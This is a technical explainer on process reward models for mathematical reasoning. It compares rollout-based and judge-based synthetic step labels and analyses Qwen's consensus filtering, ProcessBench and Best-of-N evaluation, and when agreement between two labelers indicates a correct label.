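# Consensus filtering and noise-robust training for automatically generated step labels

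## What are synthetic step labels, and how can they be wrong?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer. PRMs are usually applied to mathematics, where a language model writes out short reasoning steps and one bad step can invalidate every step after it. Given the problem and the solution so far, the PRM estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Developers use these scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search while the language model is still writing, and to reward good steps in reinforcement learning.

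A process reward model (PRM) learns from solutions whose steps are already labeled. A step label produced by a machine is called synthetic. Most PRMs train on synthetic labels because human labeling is slow and expensive, but many of these labels are wrong. Consensus filtering keeps a training example only if independent labelers give it the same label. Noise-robust training keeps the doubtful examples and reduces the effect of wrong labels by changing the training target, the loss or the labels themselves.

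Label errors carry over into the PRM's scores, and search can make them worse. At each stage, the search keeps the partial solution with the highest score, which favors steps scored too high by accident. According to *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), such a search can pick a dead end even when a workable continuation is among the candidates.

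### Human labels and PRM800K

The standard human-labeled set is OpenAI's PRM800K, introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). Human labelers read solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. "Neutral" covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. One model in the GPT-4 family generated all the solutions.

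To control quality, the team first gave candidate labelers 30 test questions and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Each later round included another 10 to 20 check problems, and the team dropped labelers whose work got worse. The team collected 1,085,590 labels in total and removed about a quarter of them, which were either quality-control items or steps that the labeler could not complete.

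Harder problems take even more effort to label. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the errors in 3,400 solutions, many of them to olympiad problems. The annotators hesitated so often that the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts looked at each solution, and up to two more joined when the first three disagreed. If no three of the five gave the same answer, the team discarded the solution, which removed about 30% of the material. The first three experts had agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest source.

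### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the labeling method that most later work builds on. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they measured that potential by sampling. A language model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to some step, and writes the rest. One such continuation to a final answer is a rollout. After k rollouts from step t, the rollout estimate is

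rollout estimate at step t = (rollouts that reach the known right answer) / k.

Papers usually call the procedure Monte Carlo (MC) estimation. It produces either a soft label, which is the rollout estimate itself, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) justify the hard label on the grounds that one successful continuation of a logical argument should be enough to show that the steps so far were sound.

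This example uses invented counts. A train ticket costs 40 euros. The price rises by 25% and then falls by 20%. A family then buys three tickets and pays with 200 euros. How much change does it get? The right answer is 80 euros. A model writes the five-step solution below, and a completer produces eight rollouts from each step.

| Step | Text of the step | Rollouts that reach 80 | Soft label | Hard label |
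|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of 40 is 10, so the price rises to 50. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% of 50 is 10. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | The new price is 50 − 10 = 30. | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 4 | Three tickets cost 3 × 30 = 90. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The change is 200 − 90 = 110. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The whole table takes 40 rollouts and no human time, but the method works only on problems with known, checkable answers. *Math-Shepherd* used a 7-billion-parameter model as the completer, with eight rollouts per step, to label roughly 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH.

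### Over-estimation and under-estimation

Step 3 in the table is wrong, since 50 − 10 is 40, yet its hard label is 1. In three of the eight rollouts, the completer corrected the error, continued with 40 and reached the right answer. Labeling a flawed step "correct" because the completer recovered from the flaw is called over-estimation. Here, the labels place the error at step 4, one step late.

Under-estimation is the opposite mistake, in which a sound step is labeled "incorrect" because the completer failed later. Suppose a competition problem is to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers x, y and z whose product is 1. A solution opens by setting x = a/b, y = b/c and z = c/a, which is always valid. A small completer continues from there but fails at the algebra in all eight attempts, so the opening step receives a 0. If the rest of the solution is also sound, the training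 set contains a correct solution labeled as having an error at step 1.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines both cases by the first-error location, which is the index of the earliest wrong step. If every step is correct, the location is "none", which the paper treats as infinity. Under-estimation means the rollouts place the first error too early, and over-estimation means they place it too late. Under-estimation tends to occur when a weak completer works on a hard problem, and over-estimation when a strong completer works on an easy one.

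Adding rollouts makes a sound step less likely to be labeled incorrect, but a flawed step more likely to be labeled correct. Suppose a completer has a 10% chance of success from a sound but difficult step. The chance that eight rollouts all fail is 0.9^8, or 43%, and it falls with more rollouts. If the completer has the same 10% chance of recovering from a flawed step, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds, and the step passes as correct, is 34% with four rollouts and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on 160 GSM8K steps that they labeled by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four rollouts, and accuracy fell as they added more, which they attributed to false positives.

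Ding and colleagues found much more noise when they ran rollouts on the expert-labeled solutions of ProcessBench. With plain rollout labels, 51.8% of the samples were noisy when the completer was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and 56.2% when it was Llama-3.1-8B. These results are closer to *Math-Shepherd*'s than they look, because *Math-Shepherd* counted single steps of grade-school problems, while Ding and colleagues worked mostly with competition problems and counted a sample as clean only if the first-error location was exactly right. At 86% accuracy per step, and if errors were independent, all five labels of a five-step solution would be right only 47% of the time.

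Both kinds of error arise because rollouts don't measure what a PRM is meant to measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) distinguishes a PRM, which should evaluate whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer. Rollouts produce training data for a value model. In the ticket example, steps 1 and 2 therefore get soft labels below 1 even though both are entirely correct.

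### Labels from a judge

The second source of synthetic labels is a judge, a language model prompted to identify the correct steps in a solution. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. They gave it the problem and the solution in numbered paragraphs, with instructions to check the paragraphs in order, recalculate where needed, and stop at the first error and explain it. The judge needs no rollouts or known answer, and it evaluates the step itself instead of what happens afterwards. On the ticket problem, a competent judge would stop at step 3.

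Judges also make mistakes. On the MATH portion of ProcessBench, the same Qwen model accepted 93.1% of the fully correct solutions but found the exact first error in only 46.3% of the flawed ones. Its typical mistake is to miss an error. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, found 83.5% of those errors and accepted 95.1% of the correct solutions, so the quality of the labels depends heavily on the judge.

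Evidence from outside mathematics is thinner. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B as a judge to label steps for a PRM that scores question answering with document search. A manual check of 50 solution attempts matched 84% of the judge's labels. In a separate audit with a frontier model, agreement beyond chance was high for steps that give an answer (kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and close to zero for intermediate reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, and their criterion, whether a thought adds useful new information, is vaguer than whether a calculation is right.

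### Why labels usually stop at the first error

Once a solution has gone wrong, it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps that follow. Step 4 of the ticket solution correctly multiplies 3 by 30 to get 90, but the price is wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite this ambiguity as the reason their benchmark requires only the earliest error. Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first 0 from their training data to avoid confusing the model, which would remove step 5 in the table above. Labeling effort also mattered to Lightman and colleagues, since a labeler who may stop at the first mistake has less to read. *AutoPRM* (2024), which trained PRMs on human labels as a baseline, instead kept the steps after the first error and marked them all incorrect.

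Stopping at the first error also reduces the number of rollouts needed for labeling. Luo and colleagues find the error by binary search. They run rollouts from the middle of the solution, move to the second half if any succeed and to the first half if none do, and repeat. The number of positions to test then grows with the logarithm of the solution's length. With this search and a scheme for reusing old rollouts, they produced 15 million labeled examples with the same amount of computation that produced 200,000 when they tested every step. However, the search relies on each test being right. On the ticket problem, three rollouts from step 3 would succeed, so the search would move on to step 4 and place the error there. This is the same wrong step that testing every step gives, reached with 16 rollouts instead of 40.

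The convention also reduces a solution's labels to one value, the location of the first error. Two labelers agree on a solution when they give the same value.

### ProcessBench F1 and Best-of-N

Researchers evaluate a finished PRM mainly in two ways. ProcessBench, the set of 3,400 expert-labeled solutions, tests whether a model can find errors. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed from easiest to hardest, and twelve different language models wrote the solutions. The model must name the first-error location in each solution. A PRM produces scores rather than locations, so the tester sets a threshold and treats the first step that scores below it as the error; *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses 0.5. A prediction that is close to the correct step gets no credit, so a PRM that flagged step 4 of the ticket solution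 would fail that case.

The benchmark reports two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on fully correct solutions, and combines them in their harmonic mean, the F1. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on rollout labels located the error in 35.2% of the flawed MATH solutions and accepted 71.9% of the correct ones. Its score is

F1 = 2 × 35.2 × 71.9 / (35.2 + 71.9) = 5061.76 / 107.1 = 47.3.

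The ordinary average would be 53.6. The harmonic mean stays closer to the weaker number, so a model can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything. Another PRM in the same study, trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data, accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located 4.0% of the errors. Its ordinary average is 49.5 and its F1 is 7.7.

Best-of-N tests whether a PRM is useful for choosing answers. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, and the PRM scores every step of each. The tester combines each solution's step scores into one score, then checks the final answer of the highest-scoring solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest one. These two rules can select different solutions. For example, suppose one solution has five steps scored 0.9 and another has two steps scored 0.8. The product is higher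 for the two-step solution (0.64 versus 0.59), but the minimum is higher for the five-step solution (0.9 versus 0.8).

A Best-of-N result needs two reference points. The baseline is the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without using a PRM. The upper limit is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right. In the main test of Zhang and colleagues, with N = 8 and seven sets of problems, the baseline was 66.2% and the upper limit was 74.7%, so a PRM could improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points.

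Best-of-N also checks only the final answer, which can be correct even when the reasoning is flawed. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A PRM that accepts such solutions isn't penalized in Best-of-N but fails those cases on ProcessBench. A method can therefore do well on one evaluation and badly on the other. When Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on rollout labels with one trained on PRM800K, the ranking on Best-of-N was the reverse of the ranking on ProcessBench.

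## How does consensus filtering work, and how much did it recover for Qwen?

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team introduced consensus filtering for PRM training data in January 2025. They labeled each solution twice, once with rollouts and once with a judge, and kept it only if both methods agreed on the location of the first error. PRMs trained on the filtered labels located errors much better than PRMs trained on rollout labels alone. The rollouts' contribution is less clear, because the judge had already given every label that passed the filter.

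### The procedure

1. The team collected about 500,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Models from the Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math series, with 7 or 72 billion parameters, wrote six to eight solutions to each problem.
2. The team split every solution into steps at its double line breaks.
3. From each step, a Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model of the corresponding size wrote eight rollouts. The first step with a hard label of 0 is the rollouts' first-error location.
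4. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked the same steps. The step where it stopped is the judge's first-error location.
5. The team compared the two locations. If they matched, the solution stayed in the training set. If they differed, the team discarded the whole solution.
6. The team deleted every step after the first error and trained the PRM on what remained.

Zhang and colleagues built the PRM from a Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a score. They trained it with cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. To score a solution with the 7B model, the user inserts a special token after each step. According to Qwen's model card, the step's score is the probability that this token is positive.

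Labeling this way takes a lot of compute. A five-step solution needs 40 rollouts and a judge's analysis, and the team runs both even for solutions it then discards. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that labeling for Qwen's 7B model took more than 2^34 generated tokens, or about 17 billion. They based the estimate on statistics from their own data because Qwen had not released its training set.

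### One solution kept and one discarded

The filter would discard the entire five-step ticket solution from the previous section, including steps 1 and 2, which both labelers mark as correct. The rollouts place the first error at step 4, while a competent judge places it at step 3, and the filter requires the two locations to match exactly.

Here is another attempt at the same problem, again with invented counts.

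| Step | Text of the step | Rollouts that reach 80 | Hard label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of 40 is 10, so the price rises to 50. | 7 of 8 | 1 | correct |
| 2 | 20% of 40 is 8, so the price falls to 42. | 0 of 8 | 0 | error |
| 3 | Three tickets cost 3 × 42 = 126. | 0 of 8 | 0 | not analyzed |
| 4 | The change is 200 − 126 = 74. | 0 of 8 | 0 | not analyzed |

Step 2 takes the discount from the original price instead of the raised one. The completer continues from the 42 in every rollout and never reaches 80. The judge flags the wrong base and stops. Both methods locate the first error at step 2, so the filter keeps the solution, and the PRM trains on step 1 with label 1 and step 2 with label 0. If a single rollout from step 2 had corrected the price, that step's hard label would have been 1, the rollouts would have located the first error at step 3, and the filter would have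 removed this solution too.

A fully correct solution passes the filter only if the judge accepts every step and at least one rollout from each step reaches the answer. The competition solution that opens with the substitution x = a/b fails the second condition because no rollout from its valid first step reaches the answer.

### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Before filtering, Zhang and colleagues tested the label sources separately. They labeled 860,000 solutions from Qwen2-Math models once with rollouts and once with the judge, then trained a 7B PRM on each set of labels. They trained a third PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, and scored all three by F1 on ProcessBench.

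| Labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The rollout and judge results can be compared directly because only the labels differ. The human row is harder to interpret because PRM800K contains different solutions, all to MATH problems, so the solutions may account for some of the difference. Still, the PRM trained on human labels did best on the two olympiad-level sets, with no problems from either in its training data.

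The two PRMs have opposite weaknesses, which the averages obscure. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, while the PRM trained on judge labels accepted 97.1%. One would expect under-estimation to make the rollout-trained PRM reject correct solutions to hard problems. On GSM8K, the judge-trained PRM accepted 99.0% of the correct solutions but located only 44.0% of the errors, against 62.3% for the rollout-trained one. The judge itself also typically misses errors.

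Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to the 860,000 solutions and kept about 40% of them, or roughly 344,000. The PRM trained on these clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge labels. The team plotted the filtered PRM's score but didn't give the number. If it was close to the judge-trained PRM's 46.5, filtering recovered about 6 of the 16 points between the PRMs trained on rollout labels and human labels. On Best-of-8, the PRMs trained on the three synthetic sets scored nearly the same.

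Duan and colleagues later wrote, in describing their baselines, that the filter removed 40% of the data. It actually removed about 60%, so their figure greatly overstates how often the two labelers agreed.

Zhang and colleagues present the result as a gain in data efficiency, since training on 40% of the examples worked as well as training on all of them. The gain applies only to training, because the team first had to run both labelers on all 860,000 solutions to find the 344,000 on which the labelers agreed. Someone who already had the judge labels could have trained an equally good PRM at this scale without the rollouts.

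### The released models and the effect of more data

Qwen's released PRMs score far higher than anything in that comparison. The table compares them with the judge that helped label their data. Here, the judge evaluates the ProcessBench solutions directly.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
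| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The 7B model is 17 points above the PRM trained on human labels and 33 points above those trained on unfiltered rollouts. Filtering does not explain all of this difference, because the released models also had more training data. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many examples they used for the release, but the largest filtered set they describe has 1.5 million, selected from 3 million, compared with 344,000 in the smaller experiment.

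Adding more data alone barely improved the results from rollout labels. In an early trial, the team trained a 7B PRM on unfiltered hard labels for all three to four million solutions to its 500,000 problems. It scored 40.2, compared with 40.1 for the PRM trained on 860,000 solutions. One likely reason is that rollout errors are systematic. A completer that can't finish olympiad algebra problems fails in the same way when given more of them, so the PRM learns the errors more thoroughly.

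With filtered labels, more data seems to have helped a great deal. The score rose from about 46 with 344,000 solutions to 73.5 for the released 7B model. The early trial is the closest thing to a control for that model, because both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and used hard labels, with solutions and rollouts generated by the same recipe. The 33-point gap between them is therefore a rough estimate of the gain from filtering at full scale, compared with about 6 points on the smaller set. In a direct test, filtering the 3 million examples down to 1.5 million also improved the PRM with either hard or soft labels, but those scores, too, appear only in a plot.

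The estimate is also rough because the two pools came from different sets of models. Qwen2-Math models wrote all 860,000 solutions in the smaller pool, while the larger pool also included solutions from the newer Qwen2.5-Math models. This difference could have helped the PRM on ProcessBench, where eight of the twelve models that wrote the test solutions belong to the Qwen family. It may also explain why half of the larger pool survived the filter but only 40% of the smaller one did. Better models produce more fully correct solutions, which are often easy for both labelers to judge.

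The released models also do well on solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, which rollouts handle badly. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over the four problem sets, the released 7B model located the error in 53.9% of them and the 72B model in 58.1%, compared with 38.2% for a 7B PRM trained on PRM800K and 3.8% for one trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* labels. A completer that starts from the flawed step will often reach the right answer too, so the step's hard label is usually 1. Consensus filtering then removes the solution if the judge flags the step, but keeps it as fully correct if the judge misses the flaw. The filtered data must therefore have held few properly labeled examples of this kind, and the PRM probably learned to catch these flaws from errors that led to wrong answers.

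### Does filtering only copy the judge?

Consensus filtering keeps a solution only when the rollouts and the judge agree, and it never changes a label. The judge alone could therefore have produced every label in the filtered set. A skeptic could argue that the method uses a lot of compute on rollouts only to train a PRM to imitate a 72-billion-parameter model.

In the experiment on 860,000 solutions, the PRM trained on all the judge labels did about as well as the one trained on the filtered set, so the rollouts had no visible effect on accuracy. They did cut the training set to about 40% of its size, but nobody knows whether a random 40% of the judge labels would have worked as well.

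The released 7B model is the main evidence against pure imitation. It scores 73.5 and its judge 61.2, and a model that only imitated its judge should not beat it by 12 points. The labels that the PRM learned from may well have been less accurate than 61.2 suggests. Zheng and colleagues had each open model analyze every ProcessBench solution eight times and took the majority verdict, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe no such vote for labeling their training data.

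The PRM and the judge also make different mistakes. On Omni-MATH, the judge located 36.6% of the errors and accepted 90.9% of the correct solutions. The PRM trained on 860,000 of the judge's labels was more lenient, locating 22.3% and accepting 95.4%. The released 7B model was stricter than both, locating 55.2% and accepting 83.0%. This is consistent with the rollouts having removed many solutions whose errors the judge had missed. But part of the gain could come from strictness alone, because F1 is higher when the two accuracies are balanced. A judge with a stricter prompt might also have located more errors while accepting fewer correct solutions.

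A PRM can also beat its judge without any outside information. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without rollouts, known answers or human labels. They placed a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and took the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to each sign. To score a proposed first-error location, they added the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after the proposed one. They scored several solutions together in one text, so that the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same 14B model, to pick the locations with the highest joint score.

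The resulting PRM beat the same model used as a judge on all four parts of ProcessBench, by 8.5 points on GSM8K and by about 13 on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The PRM averaged about 48, compared with about 37 for the judge. The PRM's information came entirely from the model's own judgments, so a PRM that outscores its judge does not prove that rollouts added anything.

This precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because the judge in that comparison read one solution at a time and could not write out an analysis. When Zheng and colleagues let the same 14B model reason in writing and vote over eight attempts, it averaged 52.2, beating the PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues overall and on each of the four parts. Qwen's 7B model beat its judge even when the judge worked this way. The unsupervised PRM shows that training can improve on a model's quick judgments, but not that training on a judge's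 labels alone can beat the judge at its best.

Repeated judging might also replace the rollouts. *ScalePRM* (2025) checked each solution many times without a reference answer and labeled each step by majority vote. A PRM trained on these labels averaged 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 66.4 of one trained on labels from a verifier that could see the reference answer. The researchers also annotated 788 steps themselves, without looking at the synthetic labels. Their annotations matched the voted labels on 89% of the steps and labels from a single check on 76%. The sample covers only 75 solutions, but the difference is large and suggests that voting can remove many of a judge's errors without any rollouts. If so, Qwen might have obtained a similar benefit by keeping the solutions that its judge labeled the same way on repeated checks.

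Duan and colleagues trained a PRM from the same 7B starting model as Qwen's, but used no rollouts and took all their labels from one judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The PRM scored 75.0, a little above Qwen's 73.5 and well below the judge's own 81.6. So a PRM of this size can reach the mid-70s on judge labels alone if the judge is good enough. The two PRMs scored similarly even though QwQ-32B scored 20 points higher than Qwen's judge, which suggests the starting model may limit the result as much as the labels do. If so, Qwen's PRM may have beaten its judge mainly because the judge was weak relative to a 7B model with strong mathematical training.

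### An experiment that would decide

The informative test that takes the least compute is one more training run, with the same 7B model trained on 344,000 solutions drawn at random from the 860,000 the judge labeled. If this model matches the PRM trained on the filtered 344,000, the rollouts only shrank the data. If it does clearly worse, agreement with the rollouts picked out the better judge labels.

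A small experiment might still miss an effect that appears only with more data, as the released models suggest. The full test would start from the pool of 3 million and compare PRMs trained on four sets of 1.5 million solutions each:

- judge labels on solutions drawn at random;
- judge labels on solutions drawn to match the filtered set in problem difficulty, number of steps and first-error location;
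- judge labels on which several runs of the same judge agree;
- judge labels on which the rollouts agree, which is Qwen's filter.

Qwen had to run its judge on the whole pool to filter it, so only the third set would require new labels. The matched set matters because filtering changes the mix of solutions as well as the quality of the labels, and a PRM trained on more flawed solutions may simply become stricter. For the same reason, each PRM should have its own score threshold, chosen on one part of the benchmark and applied to the others. Several training runs per set would show how much the scores vary by chance.

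People need to label the test solutions, as in ProcessBench, because a test labeled by the same judge would reward a PRM for repeating the judge's errors. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) take the related view that training signals in general are more vulnerable to correlated errors when they depend less on independent evidence.

If the rollout-filtered set outperforms all three alternatives, rollouts supply information that the judge lacks, and the copying objection fails. If it only ties with the set on which the judge agrees with itself, filtering works but doesn't need rollouts, and a few extra passes of the judge would take much less compute than eight rollouts from every step. If it ties with the randomly drawn labels, the skeptic is right, and the released models' scores come from the judge, the larger pool and the 7B model's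 own mathematical ability.

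## When does agreement show that a label is right, and which labelers should be paired?

Agreement between two labelers is good evidence that a label is right only if they tend to make different mistakes. When they make the same ones, a consensus filter keeps those mistakes and discards correct labels elsewhere, so the result may be no more accurate than the better labeler alone. The best-supported pairing is a weak completer with a strong one. In a small check, the labels they agreed on were about 94% accurate, compared with roughly 80% for either completer alone. Agreement between two completers of similar strength improved accuracy very little. For most other pairings, developers haven't measured how often both labelers are wrong about the same step.

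### The accuracy of agreed labels

Suppose every step is either correct or incorrect, and labeler A gives the right label 65% of the time and labeler B 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% of steps and both are wrong on 0.35 × 0.20 = 7%. Two wrong labelers always agree because there are only two possible labels. The filter therefore keeps 59% of the labels, and its precision, the share of kept labels that are right, is 52/59, or 88%.

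Now suppose A and B share a weakness and are both wrong on 15% of steps, but each labeler's accuracy stays the same.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52% | 60% |
| Only A right | 13% | 5% |
| Only B right | 28% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 7% | 15% |
| Labels kept | 59% | 75% |
| Precision | 88% | 80% |

B alone was right 80% of the time, so in the second case the filter discards a quarter of the labels without making the rest any more accurate.

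For any pair, let a and b be the two error rates, with b the smaller, and let w be the share of steps on which both labelers are wrong. Then

labels kept = 1 − a − b + 2w

precision = (1 − a − b + w) / (1 − a − b + 2w).

Setting the precision equal to 1 − b, the accuracy of the better labeler, and solving for w gives the break-even point:

w = b(1 − a − b) / (1 − 2b).

With a = 0.35 and b = 0.20, this is exactly 0.15. If A also made all of B's mistakes, w would be 0.20 and the precision would fall to 76%, below B's accuracy of 80%.

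A high rate of agreement can therefore be a bad sign. If the two labelers' accuracies are fixed, they can agree more often only by being wrong together more often. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish a pair of accurate labelers from a pair that makes the same mistakes. Telling them apart requires labels from a third source, usually people.

### How filtering thins out hard problems

Even unrelated labelers can make the same errors, because both do worse on hard problems. Suppose half of the steps come from easy problems, where A is right 90% of the time and B 95%, and half from hard ones, where they are right 55% and 65% of the time. Within each half, their errors are independent. A and B agree on 86% of the easy steps and 52% of the hard ones, so filtering reduces the share of steps from hard problems from half to 37%. The kept labels are 88% correct overall, but 99% correct on easy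 problems and 69% on hard ones.

Filtering rollouts against a judge skews the training data for problems that the completer cannot solve. If no rollout reaches the answer, every step gets a hard label of 0, and the rollouts place the first error at step 1 of every solution. The judge agrees only when step 1 is wrong or when it mistakenly marks a correct step 1 as wrong. No solution to such a problem can enter the training set as correct. For the hardest problems, the PRM therefore trains only on solutions labeled wrong at step 1, and it could learn to give a low score to the first step of any solution to a problem that looks difficult.

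### Matching a location instead of a yes-or-no label

Qwen's filter compares first-error locations, which is a stricter test than comparing single labels because two wrong labelers agree only if they pick the same wrong location. A five-step solution has six possible locations, counting "none". Suppose A is right about the location 65% of the time and B 80%, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other five locations. Both labelers are wrong on 7% of solutions, but they match on only a fifth of those, or 1.4% of all solutions. The filter keeps 53% of the solutions, and 97% of those have the right location.

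Real wrong answers aren't evenly distributed, though. When the judge misses a flaw and the completer recovers from it at every step, both methods output "none". If every shared mistake were like this, precision would drop back to 88%.

The stricter match also discards more solutions to hard problems. If the easy and hard accuracies from the previous example apply to locations in five-step solutions, the filter keeps 39% of the solutions to hard problems instead of 52%. The precision of their labels rises from 69% to 92%, but hard problems fall to 31% of the filtered data.

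### A weak completer with a strong one

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Math-Shepherd*, pairs two completers. Each produces a hard label for every step from its own rollouts. The filter drops individual steps on which the two labels differ, whereas Qwen's filter drops whole solutions.

The pairing relies on the two completers making opposite mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the problem asks for two perfect squares that differ by 133 and have the smallest possible sum. The solution so far wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak completer continues from this error and reaches a wrong answer. The strong completer gets non-integer values, switches to 19 × 7, and reaches the right answer, 205. Its rollout therefore labels the flawed step correct, while the weak completer's labels it incorrect, so the filter drops the step. The weak completer may also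 fail after a sound but difficult step where the strong one succeeds, and the filter then drops that step too.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 problems from the human-labeled PRM800K, ran eight rollouts per step, and compared the labels with the human ones. They tried six pairs made from two small and two large models. The last two columns in this table come from applying the formulas above to their accuracies.

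| Pair of completers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy where they agree | Expected if errors were independent | Implied share of steps with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B | 78.2, 80.1 | 82.3 | 93.5 | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B | 83.4, 84.7 | 85.6 | 96.5 | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2, 83.4 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B | 78.2, 84.7 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 4.5% |
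| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 80.1, 83.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 3.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-70B | 80.1, 84.7 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 3.8% |

In the pair of small models, the weaker one repeated about 80% of the better one's errors, and in the pair of large models, about 90%. In the mixed pairs, the share was about a quarter, close to what independent errors would produce. The models' developer seems to matter much less than the gap in ability. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B fail on many of the same steps despite coming from different developers, while the best result came from two Qwen models of very different strength.

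The accuracies also imply that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B agreed on about 70% of the steps, compared with 90% for the two small models and 96% for the two large ones. The pairs that agreed most often were the least accurate on the steps where they agreed.

If weak completers only under-estimated and strong ones only over-estimated, a weak and a strong completer could never both be wrong about the same step, so every label they agreed on would be right. The 4% of agreed labels that are wrong must therefore come from correct steps that neither completer can carry through to the right answer, or from flawed steps after which both still reach it. Adding more completers brought no significant improvement.

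With only 50 problems, the differences among the four mixed pairs mean little, but the gap of at least eight points between mixed and matched pairs is harder to attribute to chance. The check used text problems and text models, while the training data included problems with images. The team labeled the training data with the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and did not report a similar check for that pair.

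The cleaner labels modestly improved the finished PRM. The team trained PRMs on 5,000 filtered examples and on 5,000 random ones, then used them for Best-of-8 on MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematical questions about images. Filtering raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.1%. When the PRMs started from a model already trained to judge final answers, the increase was from 73.6% to 74.8%. On WeMath, another visual benchmark, the corresponding gains were 0.6 and 0.8 points. Majority voting without a PRM scored 71.6% on MathVista, so filtering accounted for a noticeable part of the PRM's total gain of two to three points.

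Wang and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, between 5,000 filtered examples and 300,000 unfiltered ones. With the same starting model and extra weight on flawed examples, the small set scored 75.2% on MathVista and the large set 75.5%. Preparing the small set took about one forty-fifth of the GPU time. Much of this saving is possible without filtering, because Best-of-8 scores barely improve with more data here. The random 5,000 examples were already within two points of the 300,000.

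The filter changed the balance of labels only slightly, with 21% of filtered steps labeled as flawed compared with 19% of unfiltered steps. On VisualProcessBench, which tests whether a model can judge individual steps in solutions to visual problems, the final PRM scored 65.9 and the earlier VisualPRM-8B scored 62.0. The two models differ in far more than filtering, so the result doesn't show whether agreed labels improve error detection.

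### Rollouts with a judge that runs code

Rollouts and a judge are a promising pair because they rely on different evidence. Their most likely shared error is to accept a subtle flaw that doesn't affect the final answer.

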